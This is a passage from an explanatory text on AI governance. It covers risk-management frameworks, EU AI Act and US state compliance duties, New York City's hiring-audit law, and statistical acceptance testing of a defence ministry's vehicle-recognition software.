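| Estimate likelihood and severity | Document both for each impact (Map), then test (Measure) | Analyse consequences and realistic likelihood |
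| Choose controls | Plan responses to high-priority risks (Manage) | Select controls and compare them with the annex |
| Accept or refuse residual risk | Decide whether to proceed and document what remains (Manage) | Obtain approval from designated managers |
| Monitor | Track risks and incidents (Measure, Manage) | Repeat assessments, audit internally and report to top management |

NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 overlap enough that NIST has matched its outcomes one by one to passages in the standard's final draft. The main difference is how much each requires of its users. NIST says that its actions "do not constitute a checklist" and lets users pick the parts that suit them. To conform to ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation must have designated managers approve the residual risks, and it must keep records of how it assessed and treated its risks.

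Neither document sets a limit like the ministry's 1%. NIST explicitly declines to prescribe a risk tolerance, and under ISO/IEC 42001 each organisation sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. Two ministries could therefore follow the same document faithfully even if one accepted 50 wrong marks a month and the other refused to accept 10. An outsider can infer from conformity only that an organisation followed the steps and recorded its decision.

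Version 1.0 of the NIST framework is still current, though NIST is revising it. According to a notice on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House instructed the agency in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. This could affect the outcomes on diverse teams and on the environmental impact of training models, but it does not change the cycle itself. NIST has also added "profiles", which adapt the framework to a particular technology or sector. It published one for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for another, on critical infrastructure, in April 2026.

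Europe adopted the ISO standard on 18 March 2026, according to Standards.ie's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026). BSI, the British standards body, confirms in *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) that the 2026 edition has the same requirements as the 2023 one.

### Objections to the method

A risk assessment can look precise even when many of its numbers are guesses. Many AI risks have no record of past events from which to calculate a likelihood. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, add that AI systems change so quickly that past incidents predict future ones poorly. They rely instead on their earlier survey of 272 experts, who rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. Assuming business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. This may be the best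 information available, but it is expert opinion rather than measurement, and people who choose to study AI risk may worry about it more than other well-informed people do.

The ministry is in a better position because it can measure the software's error rate, but it still has to guess how attentive its analysts will be in wartime and how often a wrong mark will lead to a strike. The usual argument for guessing is that the ministry has to decide anyway, and a guess on paper is easier to challenge than one in an official's head. It should write the guess as a range. If analysts catch between 50% and 90% of wrong marks, then between 10 and 50 out of 100 will pass. Because that range is so wide, the ministry should measure how many wrong marks its analysts catch before it spends money on anything else. For risks that nobody can measure, NIST asks organisations to record the gap, and it points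 out that a lack of measurement does not mean the risk is high or low.

A risk matrix, a common tool for ranking risks, can put them in the wrong order. It is a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other, often coloured from green to red. Suppose one band of likelihood runs up to 10% a year and the next from 10% to 50%, and a single band of severity covers harm to between 10 and 99 people. The matrix then ranks an 11% chance of harming 10 people above a 9% chance of harming 99, even though the expected harm is 1.1 people a year in the first case and 8.9 in the second.

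Bands can also hide the effect of a control. If the ministry's matrix has a band for 10 to 99 wrong marks a month, the attentive analyst and the over-trusting one fall in the same square, and training or hidden marks would appear to have no effect. This is a weakness of matrices more than of risk management. ISO/IEC 42001 calls for assessments that can give "consistent, valid and comparable results", and neither it nor the NIST framework requires a grid. A matrix is good enough for sorting a long list of risks into those that need study and those that probably don't, but actual numbers are better where they are available.

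Clarke objects more fundamentally that conventional risk assessment takes the organisation's point of view, so it counts harm to other people only to the extent that it may cause material harm to the organisation. On this approach, the ministry would treat a wrongly marked truck as a possible scandal, and would give it almost no weight in a place without journalists.

Clarke proposes a separate assessment from the perspective of each affected group, with its own account of what is valuable and what counts as harm, alongside the organisation's own assessment. Representative or advocacy organisations can speak for large groups. Separate assessments would improve the ministry's list of harms but do less to improve its decision, because in Clarke's scheme they feed into a single design process that the organisation still runs. He also argues that organisations should do this out of self-interest,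 because people who suffer harm will come to distrust AI and oppose its use. That may persuade a bank whose angry customers could leave, but civilians in a foreign war zone can't apply that kind of pressure.

The newer documents incorporate part of his criticism. NIST counts harm to individuals, communities and the environment as well as to organisations. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess the consequences for individuals and societies, and to consider the results when it assesses risk. However, the standard also describes the relevant risks as those that help or hinder the organisation's own AI objectives, and it lets the organisation decide whether to share the impact assessment with anyone outside.

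Some guidance still describes risk in terms of harm to the organisation. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (October 2026) announced draft guidance on fitting technology risks, including those from AI, into an organisation's overall risk management. The draft would have organisations express these risks in "financial, mission, and reputational terms" so that executives can compare them with other risks. This makes comparison easier, but a person's death is counted only if it is expressed as a cost to the organisation's mission or reputation.

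Other critics object to weighing expected harms against expected benefits at all, because a large enough benefit can then justify almost any harm to a few people. Rights exist partly to prevent that. Suppose the ministry's software saves many soldiers and contributes to the deaths of a few civilians. The benefits may outweigh the harms overall, but the civilians never agreed to this trade-off and get nothing from it.

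One reply is to treat rights as limits that apply before any weighing. The ministry would rule out certain uses in the first step, whatever their benefits, and manage the risks of the rest. ISO/IEC 42001 lists prohibited uses of AI among the things to consider at that stage. NIST describes its framework as "rights-preserving". A January 2025 copy of its website, NIST (2025), also refers readers to a US State Department guide to managing AI risks in line with international human rights. But none of the framework's 72 outcomes identifies a right that no benefit may outweigh, so the organisation has to set that limit itself.

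Limits cannot fully replace risk management, because almost everything a government does carries some chance of killing a bystander. A right never to be exposed to any risk would rule out ambulances as well as drones. A right to reasonable care is more workable, but to decide what care is reasonable, someone has to estimate how much danger remains and what it would take to reduce it.

### Whether organisations follow the process

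NIST wrote in 2023 that using its framework alone would not supply the necessary incentives or change an organisation's culture, and it left evaluations of the framework's effectiveness for later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes leadership and incentives as important to how risk policies work in practice.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), an interview study by Ali and colleagues of people who worked on AI ethics in technology companies, found that the companies' policies, practices and outcomes did not match. The companies put the product and its performance figures first. Staff who wanted to raise an ethical problem had little formal authority, so they had to rely on personal influence, often at considerable risk to themselves. The researchers thought this risk might be especially high for people from marginalised backgrounds. In risk management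 terms, these companies had people who could identify harms but nobody with a duty to respond.

The work has become more routine since then. Deng and colleagues reviewed studies published up to August 2025 and found that companies increasingly use toolkits, guidelines and documentation, although these often fit poorly with particular products and ways of working. Practitioners had also begun to consult outsiders such as end users and domain experts, though with considerable friction.

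This research describes risk management work better than it measures the results. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews can establish that a company holds risk reviews, but they are a poor way to find out whether the reviews prevent harm. About 80% of the studies included participants from the United States, while only nine included anyone from Asia. Several of the reviewers work at Microsoft, which gives them a good view of the field but may also make them less critical of it.

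The companies that build the most capable models have published safety plans with large gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers. The median score was 20% on risk governance, which covers who is responsible for a risk, who may challenge a decision and who audits the process. No developer had a central function coordinating all of its AI risk management. Eight of the 12 scored zero for having an executive risk officer, and seven scored zero for internal audit. The scores reflect only what the companies had put in writing by late 2025, and some may do more in practice. But a missing risk officer is a serious omission in a document meant to reassure the public, because readers can't tell who would refuse an unacceptable risk.

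Saeri and colleagues looked beyond AI developers. They searched 539 public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900 for any acknowledgement of the 24 kinds of AI risk that the experts had rated. Among the 100 largest, 32% acknowledged none. The researchers estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 70%.

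Companies were more likely to mention a risk if the experts considered their sector more vulnerable to it, but even in the most vulnerable sectors, most companies did not mention it. The companies best placed to address a risk were no more likely than others to acknowledge it. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend.

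These figures don't necessarily contradict Stanford HAI's finding that only 11% of businesses had no responsible AI policy in 2025, because the two measure different things in different sets of companies. A business can have a policy that names no particular risk, and it can manage a risk without telling the public. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure is an imperfect sign of what companies do. A company may also list risks that it does nothing about. When they emailed companies to invite corrections, 173 emails were delivered and 16 companies replied. The study does show that, for most of the largest companies, an outsider cannot tell from the public documents whether anyone has carried out even the second step of the cycle.

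Saeri and colleagues want companies to report on a standard set of AI risks, and take climate reporting as their model. They cite Downar and colleagues (2021), who found that listed companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8% relative to European competitors after the United Kingdom required them to publish those emissions. A similar rule for AI might achieve less, because AI risks are much harder to count than emissions.

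## Compliance with legal duties

Under the voluntary frameworks, each organisation decides how much risk to accept, what to tell the public and whether to do the work at all. Laws can remove some of that discretion. Compliance means meeting the duties set by a law, a contract or a binding policy, and an outside party can usually penalise an organisation that fails to comply.

Compliance differs from ethics and safety because it depends on what a particular text requires. Suppose an employer in New York City uses software to screen job applicants, and a city law requires it to publish statistics on how often the software selects men and women. If the employer publishes figures showing that women do much worse, it has complied with this law, although the software may be doing a lot of harm. Another employer, whose software treats both sexes equally, breaks the law if it forgets to publish.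 It is therefore of little use to know that an organisation has complied without knowing what its duty was.

### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, bans a few uses of AI and regulates "high-risk" systems closely. It requires some other systems, such as chatbots, to disclose that they are AI, and leaves most of the rest alone. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties.

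A system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act because it is a product that already needs outside safety approval, such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because its purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes software that ranks job applicants. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples of the listed fields.

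Most of the duties in the EU AI Act fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A provider in California that sells in the EU has the same duties as one in Berlin, under the scope article in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Duty | What the provider must do | For software that ranks job applicants |
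|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and keep reviewing them throughout the system's life | Consider which groups the ranking could disadvantage and how employers might misuse it |
| Data | Train and test on relevant, sufficiently representative data, and look for bias | Check whether the past hiring decisions in the data favoured men |
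| Documentation | Describe the design and testing, build in automatic logs and write instructions for users | Record the version, the test results and the kinds of job the software suits |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits and override or stop it | Let recruiters see why an applicant ranked low and change the result |
| Accuracy | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and declare the accuracy in the instructions | Report how well the rankings predict performance in the job |
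| Quality management | Keep written procedures for design, testing, monitoring and incident reporting, with clear responsibilities | Name the manager who approves each new version |

Employers that use the software have lighter duties, such as following the instructions, assigning trained people to oversee it and telling applicants about it.

These duties are much more specific than "AI should be fair", but most still depend on a word that someone has to interpret. The data must be "sufficiently" representative, the accuracy "appropriate" and the residual risk "acceptable". None of these terms sets a number that a tester can check, as the defence ministry's 1% limit does. The Act also requires providers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, but it doesn't specify what share of the software's errors those people have to catch.

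Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that the system meets the requirements, a step called conformity assessment. For most of the listed uses, including employment, the provider does this itself, under a procedure that the European Commission's *Article 43* calls "internal control". Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out the steps. The provider checks that its quality management system complies with the Act, checks its technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that its design and development process matches that documentation. It then signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the system. Biometric systems need an outside assessor, known as a notified body, unless the provider has followed the relevant official standards. VDE, a German engineering association, explains that a substantial modification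 requires a new assessment unless the provider planned and documented the change in advance.

For most listed uses, then, the company that wants to sell the software is the first to judge whether it complies. This is weaker than an independent check but stronger than a company's promise to follow its own principles. The signed declaration makes the provider legally responsible for its claim that the software complies. Authorities can later demand the documents, order the provider to withdraw the system, and fine a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

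### Missing standards and later dates

The EU expects technical standards to supply most of the detail the Act leaves out. At the Commission's request, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC draft "harmonised" standards. The Commission reviews each one and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Providers may use other methods, but they must then show themselves that they meet the requirements.

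This gives the people who draft the standards a lot of influence over what "appropriate" accuracy will mean in practice. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has questioned the Commission about how it reviews the AI standards and whether the drafting is transparent and inclusive.

The standards are also late. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records that the Commission asked for them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard to support the Act, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it. The others are still in development.

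EN 18286 applies to every sector and covers the provider's quality management system (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). A company that sells hiring software can therefore get a presumption that its internal procedures comply, but can't yet get one for the software's data or accuracy. ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption under the Act, although Europe has adopted it.

The high-risk duties for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a month before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to the regulation, the dates changed because the standards were not ready and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that will enforce the duties.

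Other parts of the Act already apply. The original bans took effect in February 2025, and the duties for developers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. This ban also covers systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material because the provider has not adopted adequate safeguards.

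The omnibus exempts many older systems from the high-risk duties. A company that sells one copy of its hiring software on 1 December 2027 can keep selling the same version to private employers without meeting those duties until it significantly changes the design. Companies that often update their software will lose this exemption quickly, but it gives others a reason to leave an old version unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, even if they haven't changed.

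The omnibus also weakened a duty that already applied. Providers and users of AI previously had to do their best to ensure that staff understood it sufficiently. Now they must take measures to "support the development" of that understanding, without having to guarantee any particular level of it. An employer could probably comply by providing training, even if staff learned little from it.

The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes to it are "more cosmetic than real", because the EU mainly gave itself more time. She is right that most of the duties for listed uses are unchanged. It is hard to judge whether they are excessive before anyone has had to meet them or seen the standards for interpreting them.

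### The military exclusion

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever supplies them. A defence ministry's military drone software therefore falls outside it. A commercial product that ranks applicants for a desk job at the same ministry would probably count as high-risk.

EU lawmakers gave two main reasons for this. National security is the responsibility of the member states, and the lawmakers considered international law a more suitable framework for the use of force. International law requires soldiers to distinguish civilians from military targets, and many states must also review new weapons for legality. But it doesn't specify what a software supplier must log, how it must test its data or what accuracy it must declare.

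The exclusion depends on how the software is used, so the ministry would lose it by lending the software to the police. The software might then count as high-risk, depending on what the police did with it. The ministry could also write the Act's requirements into its contract with the supplier, which would bind the supplier to them even though the Act does not.

### Frontier developers in California and New York

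Two American states have taken a narrower approach by regulating the companies that build the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws put their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

In California, these large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as an attack with a biological weapon that the model helped someone make. The framework must explain how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous,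 what it will do in that case, and how it protects the model from theft. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and must not punish employees who warn of serious risks. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. New York similarly requires a published framework, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has passed a similar law that also requires developers to commission independent audits.

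Neither the California nor the New York law sets a level of risk that a developer may not exceed. Each developer writes its own safety plan, and the state can punish the developer for not publishing the plan, not following it or lying about it. This is a real change from 2025, when companies could drop a published safety commitment with little legal consequence. But a vague plan is easier to comply with than a strict one, so the laws could reward vagueness. Developers' safety plans had large gaps before either law took effect.

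### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is a useful test of legal duties for AI because researchers have had time to study its effects. The law took effect in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must commission an independent "bias audit" every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

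impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

If the tool selects 50% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. US federal agencies have traditionally used a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method may be discriminatory. The tool would need to select at least 40% of female applicants to reach a ratio of 0.8.

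Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the 0.6 figure, but not to improve it or stop using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and an applicant could use the published figure in a lawsuit. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that early news coverage nevertheless described the law as making companies prove that their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist".

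An impact ratio can also mislead when demographic data are missing. Gerchick and colleagues studied all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months and concluded that missing data could often be hiding ratios below 0.8. Suppose a tool selects 250 of 500 men and 210 of 500 women. The ratio for women is 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84, which looks acceptable. Suppose also that the tool selected 60 of another 200 applicants who did not state their sex. The published ratio would still be 0.84, but the true ratio would be 0.77 if those applicants were all women (270 of 700 women selected, or about 39%) and 0.95 if they were all men.

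For tools that score applicants, the audit reports how many people in each group scored above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5% could therefore report equal figures for men and women while interviewing almost only men. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) adds that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

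The larger problem was finding any audits. In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 as job seekers would, with up to 30 minutes for each employer. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers had found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

The study cannot show that about 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have sent their notices only to people who applied. Many could have decided that the law did not cover them. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said it didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an employer has published nothing and an outsider cannot tell whether it has broken the law.

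The law's definition makes it easy to influence whether a tool is covered. It covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose one employer gives the software's score 40% of the weight, and an interview and a written test 30% each. The law covers that employer because the score has the most weight. Another employer gives the same software's score and an interview 50% each. This employer relies on the software more, but is exempt as long as the score never overrules a person.

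The results that employers did publish were suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private. Wright and colleagues cannot prove that employers hid bad results, but employers had a clear incentive to do so. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, whereas publishing a low ratio could help applicants win a discrimination case that would cost the employer much more.

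The city did little to change this calculation. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the law's first two years and called enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city agency responsible had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the agency.

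The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It now has a new commissioner, more money and more staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to expect tougher enforcement, including on algorithmic decisions.

### Symbolic compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman described a similar problem in employment law long before AI hiring tools were common. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but specified little about what employers had to do. *Working Law* (2016), which draws on decades of her research, traces how employers responded by creating equal opportunity offices, written policies and complaints procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers spread these measures until they became the normal signs of a fair employer. Judges then began to accept them as evidence that an employer had treated people fairly, often without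 asking whether the measures worked.

Edelman calls measures such as complaints offices "symbolic structures". Symbolic compliance occurs when people treat having a procedure as a substitute for achieving the outcome the law was meant to produce. She does not claim that the measures are always useless or that managers are insincere. A complaints office might reduce discrimination at one company and do nothing at another, and the danger is that outsiders stop checking whether it works.

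A reader who sees that a tool has had an "independent bias audit" under Local Law 144 may well assume that it is unbiased, even if the audit reported a ratio of 0.6. The ministry could create the same problem by requiring a record that an analyst had reviewed every mark, because the record would look the same whether the analyst was attentive or too trusting.

The AI Act could also lead authorities to defer to companies' procedures. In Edelman's account, judges came to do this gradually, but the EU has written a form of deference into the law through the presumption of conformity, under which providers are presumed to comply if they follow certain standards. The only standard that provides this presumption so far is about procedures. As safeguards, the Commission reviews each standard, authorities can challenge a provider that follows one, and the Act has substantive requirements for data,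 accuracy and oversight that Local Law 144 lacks. But if the remaining standards mostly require providers to choose a measure and document the result, without setting limits, authorities will find it hard to show that a well-documented system is unacceptable.

### The case for legal sanctions

The main argument for law is that, unlike ethical principles, it imposes duties the organisation didn't choose, gives an outsider the power to investigate, and penalises breaches. Reading a code of ethics made no measurable difference in the experiments with developers.

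Legal pressure can also make procedures less symbolic. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, compared diversity programmes at 708 American workplaces over three decades. Giving particular people responsibility for progress did more to increase the number of women and Black people in management than training managers about bias. Some programmes worked better at companies subject to federal affirmative action rules, which typically put a manager in charge of compliance. Companies chose their own programmes, so other differences between them may explain part of these results. Still, the results suggest that a procedure is more likely to work when someone is accountable for the outcome.

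Even Local Law 144 changed some behaviour. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York City to comply with the law, though it used them elsewhere. That is only one company, and it is unclear whether its applicants were better off, since human recruiters can be biased too and no law requires employers to publish an impact ratio for human decisions.

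A sanction deters people only as much as they expect to face it. If the city spots one violation in 17, as the Comptroller's comparison roughly suggests, a $1,500 fine costs an employer about $88 per violation on average. Detecting one in two would raise the average to $750 without any change in the law. Employers that publish nothing are probably harder to catch than those in the Comptroller's sample, because the city has to find out whether they use a tool and how much weight they give it.

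Most of these weaknesses come from choices the city made that another legislature could avoid. A legislature could require every employer that uses a hiring tool to register it, however much weight the tool carries in the decision, so that an employer's silence would no longer be ambiguous. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public collection of audits, which would make it much harder for an employer to hide a report or quietly replace it. The AI Act already goes some way towards this. A provider that believes its system is exempt from the high-risk duties, even though its intended use is listed as high-risk, must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database.

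A legislature could also set a minimum impact ratio, but an employer could meet a minimum of 0.8 by selecting more women at random, or by selecting fewer men, without making the tool any better at judging applicants. When there are few applicants, chance alone would push some fair tools below the minimum. The city avoided these problems by requiring only disclosure, but it relied on applicants and their lawyers to act on the figures, which most employers never published.

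## Testing and evaluation

Someone has to check whether an AI system meets the limits set by law, contract or an organisation's own policy. This work is usually called testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) argue that defence ministries should write explicit, testable requirements, tell suppliers what error rates and confidence thresholds they expect, and keep enough in-house expertise to test suppliers' claims.

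### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a system meets its written requirements. Validation means checking that it does what its users need under real conditions. The defence ministry's software might meet its requirement to mark fewer than 1% of civilian vehicles as military, but take four minutes to process each image, by which time the vehicle has gone. If nobody wrote a requirement about speed, verification will not reveal the problem. Software could also fail verification with an error rate of 1.2% and still be more useful to analysts than anything else they have.

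Project Maven, the US military's best-known AI programme, began in 2017 with software to identify objects in drone footage. The team met its target of getting the software into the field that year, deploying it in Somalia. But the special operations troops there found it useless and disconnected it, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project. The software later became more helpful, although more than half of its detections were still wrong.

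Tests also differ in how closely they resemble real use. In a laboratory test, the ministry would run the software on recorded footage of vehicles whose true type it knows. This is cheap, and testers can repeat it exactly for every new version, but the footage may be cleaner than what a drone sends back in wartime. In a field test, testers would fly the drone over vehicles on a training ground, which adds vibration, haze and a poor video link. In an operational test, the analysts who will use the system work with all of it at their normal pace while other soldiers try to hide vehicles from them. This comes closest to validation, but it is expensive, hard to repeat and unlikely to include enough vehicles to measure an error rate of 1%. The ministry therefore needs laboratory tests to measure the error rate, and field and operational tests to find what the laboratory tests missed.

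### Why machine learning is hard to test

Buyers of complex equipment usually run acceptance tests before taking delivery. These tests work best when engineers have specified what each part should do. If a programmer writes a rule that shuts a valve above a certain pressure, testers can read the rule and try pressures just above and below the limit.

With machine learning, developers give the software labelled examples, and a training process adjusts its internal numbers, often millions of them, until its answers mostly match the labels. In software that identifies military vehicles, for example, nobody writes down what makes a truck military, so testers have no rule to inspect. They can only try a sample of cases and infer how the software will handle the rest. The software may also have learned the wrong thing. If most of the military vehicles in the training footage were on dirt tracks,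 it may partly be recognising dirt tracks, and it will still do well on test footage with the same pattern.

Performance can also change when the software stays the same but the world changes. Many American hospitals use a program that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Piatek reports in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the number of alerts jumped at 24 hospitals when COVID-19 arrived, even though cancelled operations had left them with fewer patients. Researchers call such a change "dataset shift".

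Updates change the product even when the world around it stays the same. A programmer who fixes one rule in ordinary software can often show that the other rules still work as before. Retraining can change how a model responds to anything, so the old test results may no longer apply. Customers who use a model over the internet may not control when it is updated. In 2026 Google retired its Gemini 3.5 Flash model and sent requests for it to a successor, so *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) left the model out of its results. The ministry could require a new test before each update, but it would wait longer for improvements and security fixes.

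### How many vehicles to test

Software with an error rate of exactly 1% has a 37% chance of getting all 100 civilian vehicles right in a test of 100, so a test for 95% confidence has to include enough vehicles to bring the chance of an error-free result down to 5% or less.

If the true error rate is p and the vehicles are independent of one another, the chance of no errors among n vehicles is (1 − p)^n. The ministry therefore needs the smallest n for which:

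0.99^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 2.9957 / 0.01005 = 298.07

The test needs 299 civilian vehicles, all of which the software must get right.

Statisticians call the shortcut for this the rule of three. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the condition becomes roughly np ≥ 2.996, or about 3. If a test of n cases produces no errors, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. With no errors in 30 vehicles, that limit is about 10%, and with no errors in 3,000, it is about 0.1%.

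Suppose the software makes one error. The ministry can allow for this by planning a larger test. Software with an error rate of 1% makes either no errors or exactly one with probability:

0.99^n + n × 0.01 × 0.99^(n−1)

This first falls below 5% at 473 vehicles. The same method gives 628 vehicles if the ministry allows two errors.

| Civilian vehicles | Errors allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% | If it is 0.5% | If it is 0.1% |
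|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 5% | 32% | 92% |
| 628 | 2 | 5% | 39% | 97% |

All three tests protect the ministry equally well against software just over the limit, but the shortest one often rejects good software. A product with an error rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the ministry's limit, would fail it about a quarter of the time. If the ministry can afford the footage, the longer tests are better value.

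The ministry has to choose one of these tests in advance. If it plans for 299 vehicles, sees one error and then extends the test to 473, software with a true error rate of 1% will pass about 7.6% of the time, because it has two chances. Repeated submissions have a larger effect. A supplier that submitted a new version every month, each with an error rate of 1%, would have a 46% chance of passing at least once in a year. The ministry should therefore count failed attempts as well as the successful one. It should also keep the test footage from the supplier, who could otherwise tune the software to it. The British armed forces' AI Model Arena, which compares suppliers' models, is one attempt to give the buyer control over testing.

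The calculation also assumes that the vehicles are independent. If testers film 30 trucks ten times each, the 300 clips give them not much more information than one clip of each truck would, because software that gets a truck right once will probably get it right again. In the worst case, a perfect score shows only that the error rate is below about 10%.

### Summer footage and snow

If the testers film all 299 vehicles in summer daylight, the result applies only to those conditions. Snow can hide a vehicle's outline and the road it is on, and the software may never have processed an image of a truck in snow. More summer footage would not fix this, because the formula assumes that the test vehicles are a random sample of those the software will encounter.

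Project Maven seems to have had this difficulty in Ukraine. *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, 2024) cites a Bloomberg report that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, falling to 30% in snow. These figures are more than two years old and concern missed tanks rather than wrongly marked civilian vehicles, so they can't be compared with the ministry's 1%, but they do show how much a change in the weather can affect accuracy.

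Mixing the conditions in a single test can hide the problem. Suppose the software wrongly marks 0.2% of civilian vehicles in summer and 8% in snow, and 90% of the test footage is from summer. Its overall error rate is 0.98%, which is within the 1% limit. But in a month of snow with 10,000 civilian vehicles, it would wrongly mark 800, when the limit is 100.

The ministry could set the 1% limit for each condition separately, with at least 299 vehicles in each. Covering four seasons by day and by night would take 2,392 vehicles, or 7,176 at three flying heights. Since no test can cover every combination, the official can approve the software for the tested conditions and forbid its use in others. Someone must then monitor for changes to untested conditions, such as the start of snowfall.

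### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems' sepsis model, which issued so many alerts during the pandemic, is also a well-documented case of a supplier's claim failing outside the supplier's own tests. The model gives each patient a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score is above a chosen threshold. More than half of American hospitals and health systems use Epic's software, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the sepsis model.

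Epic reported that the model had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

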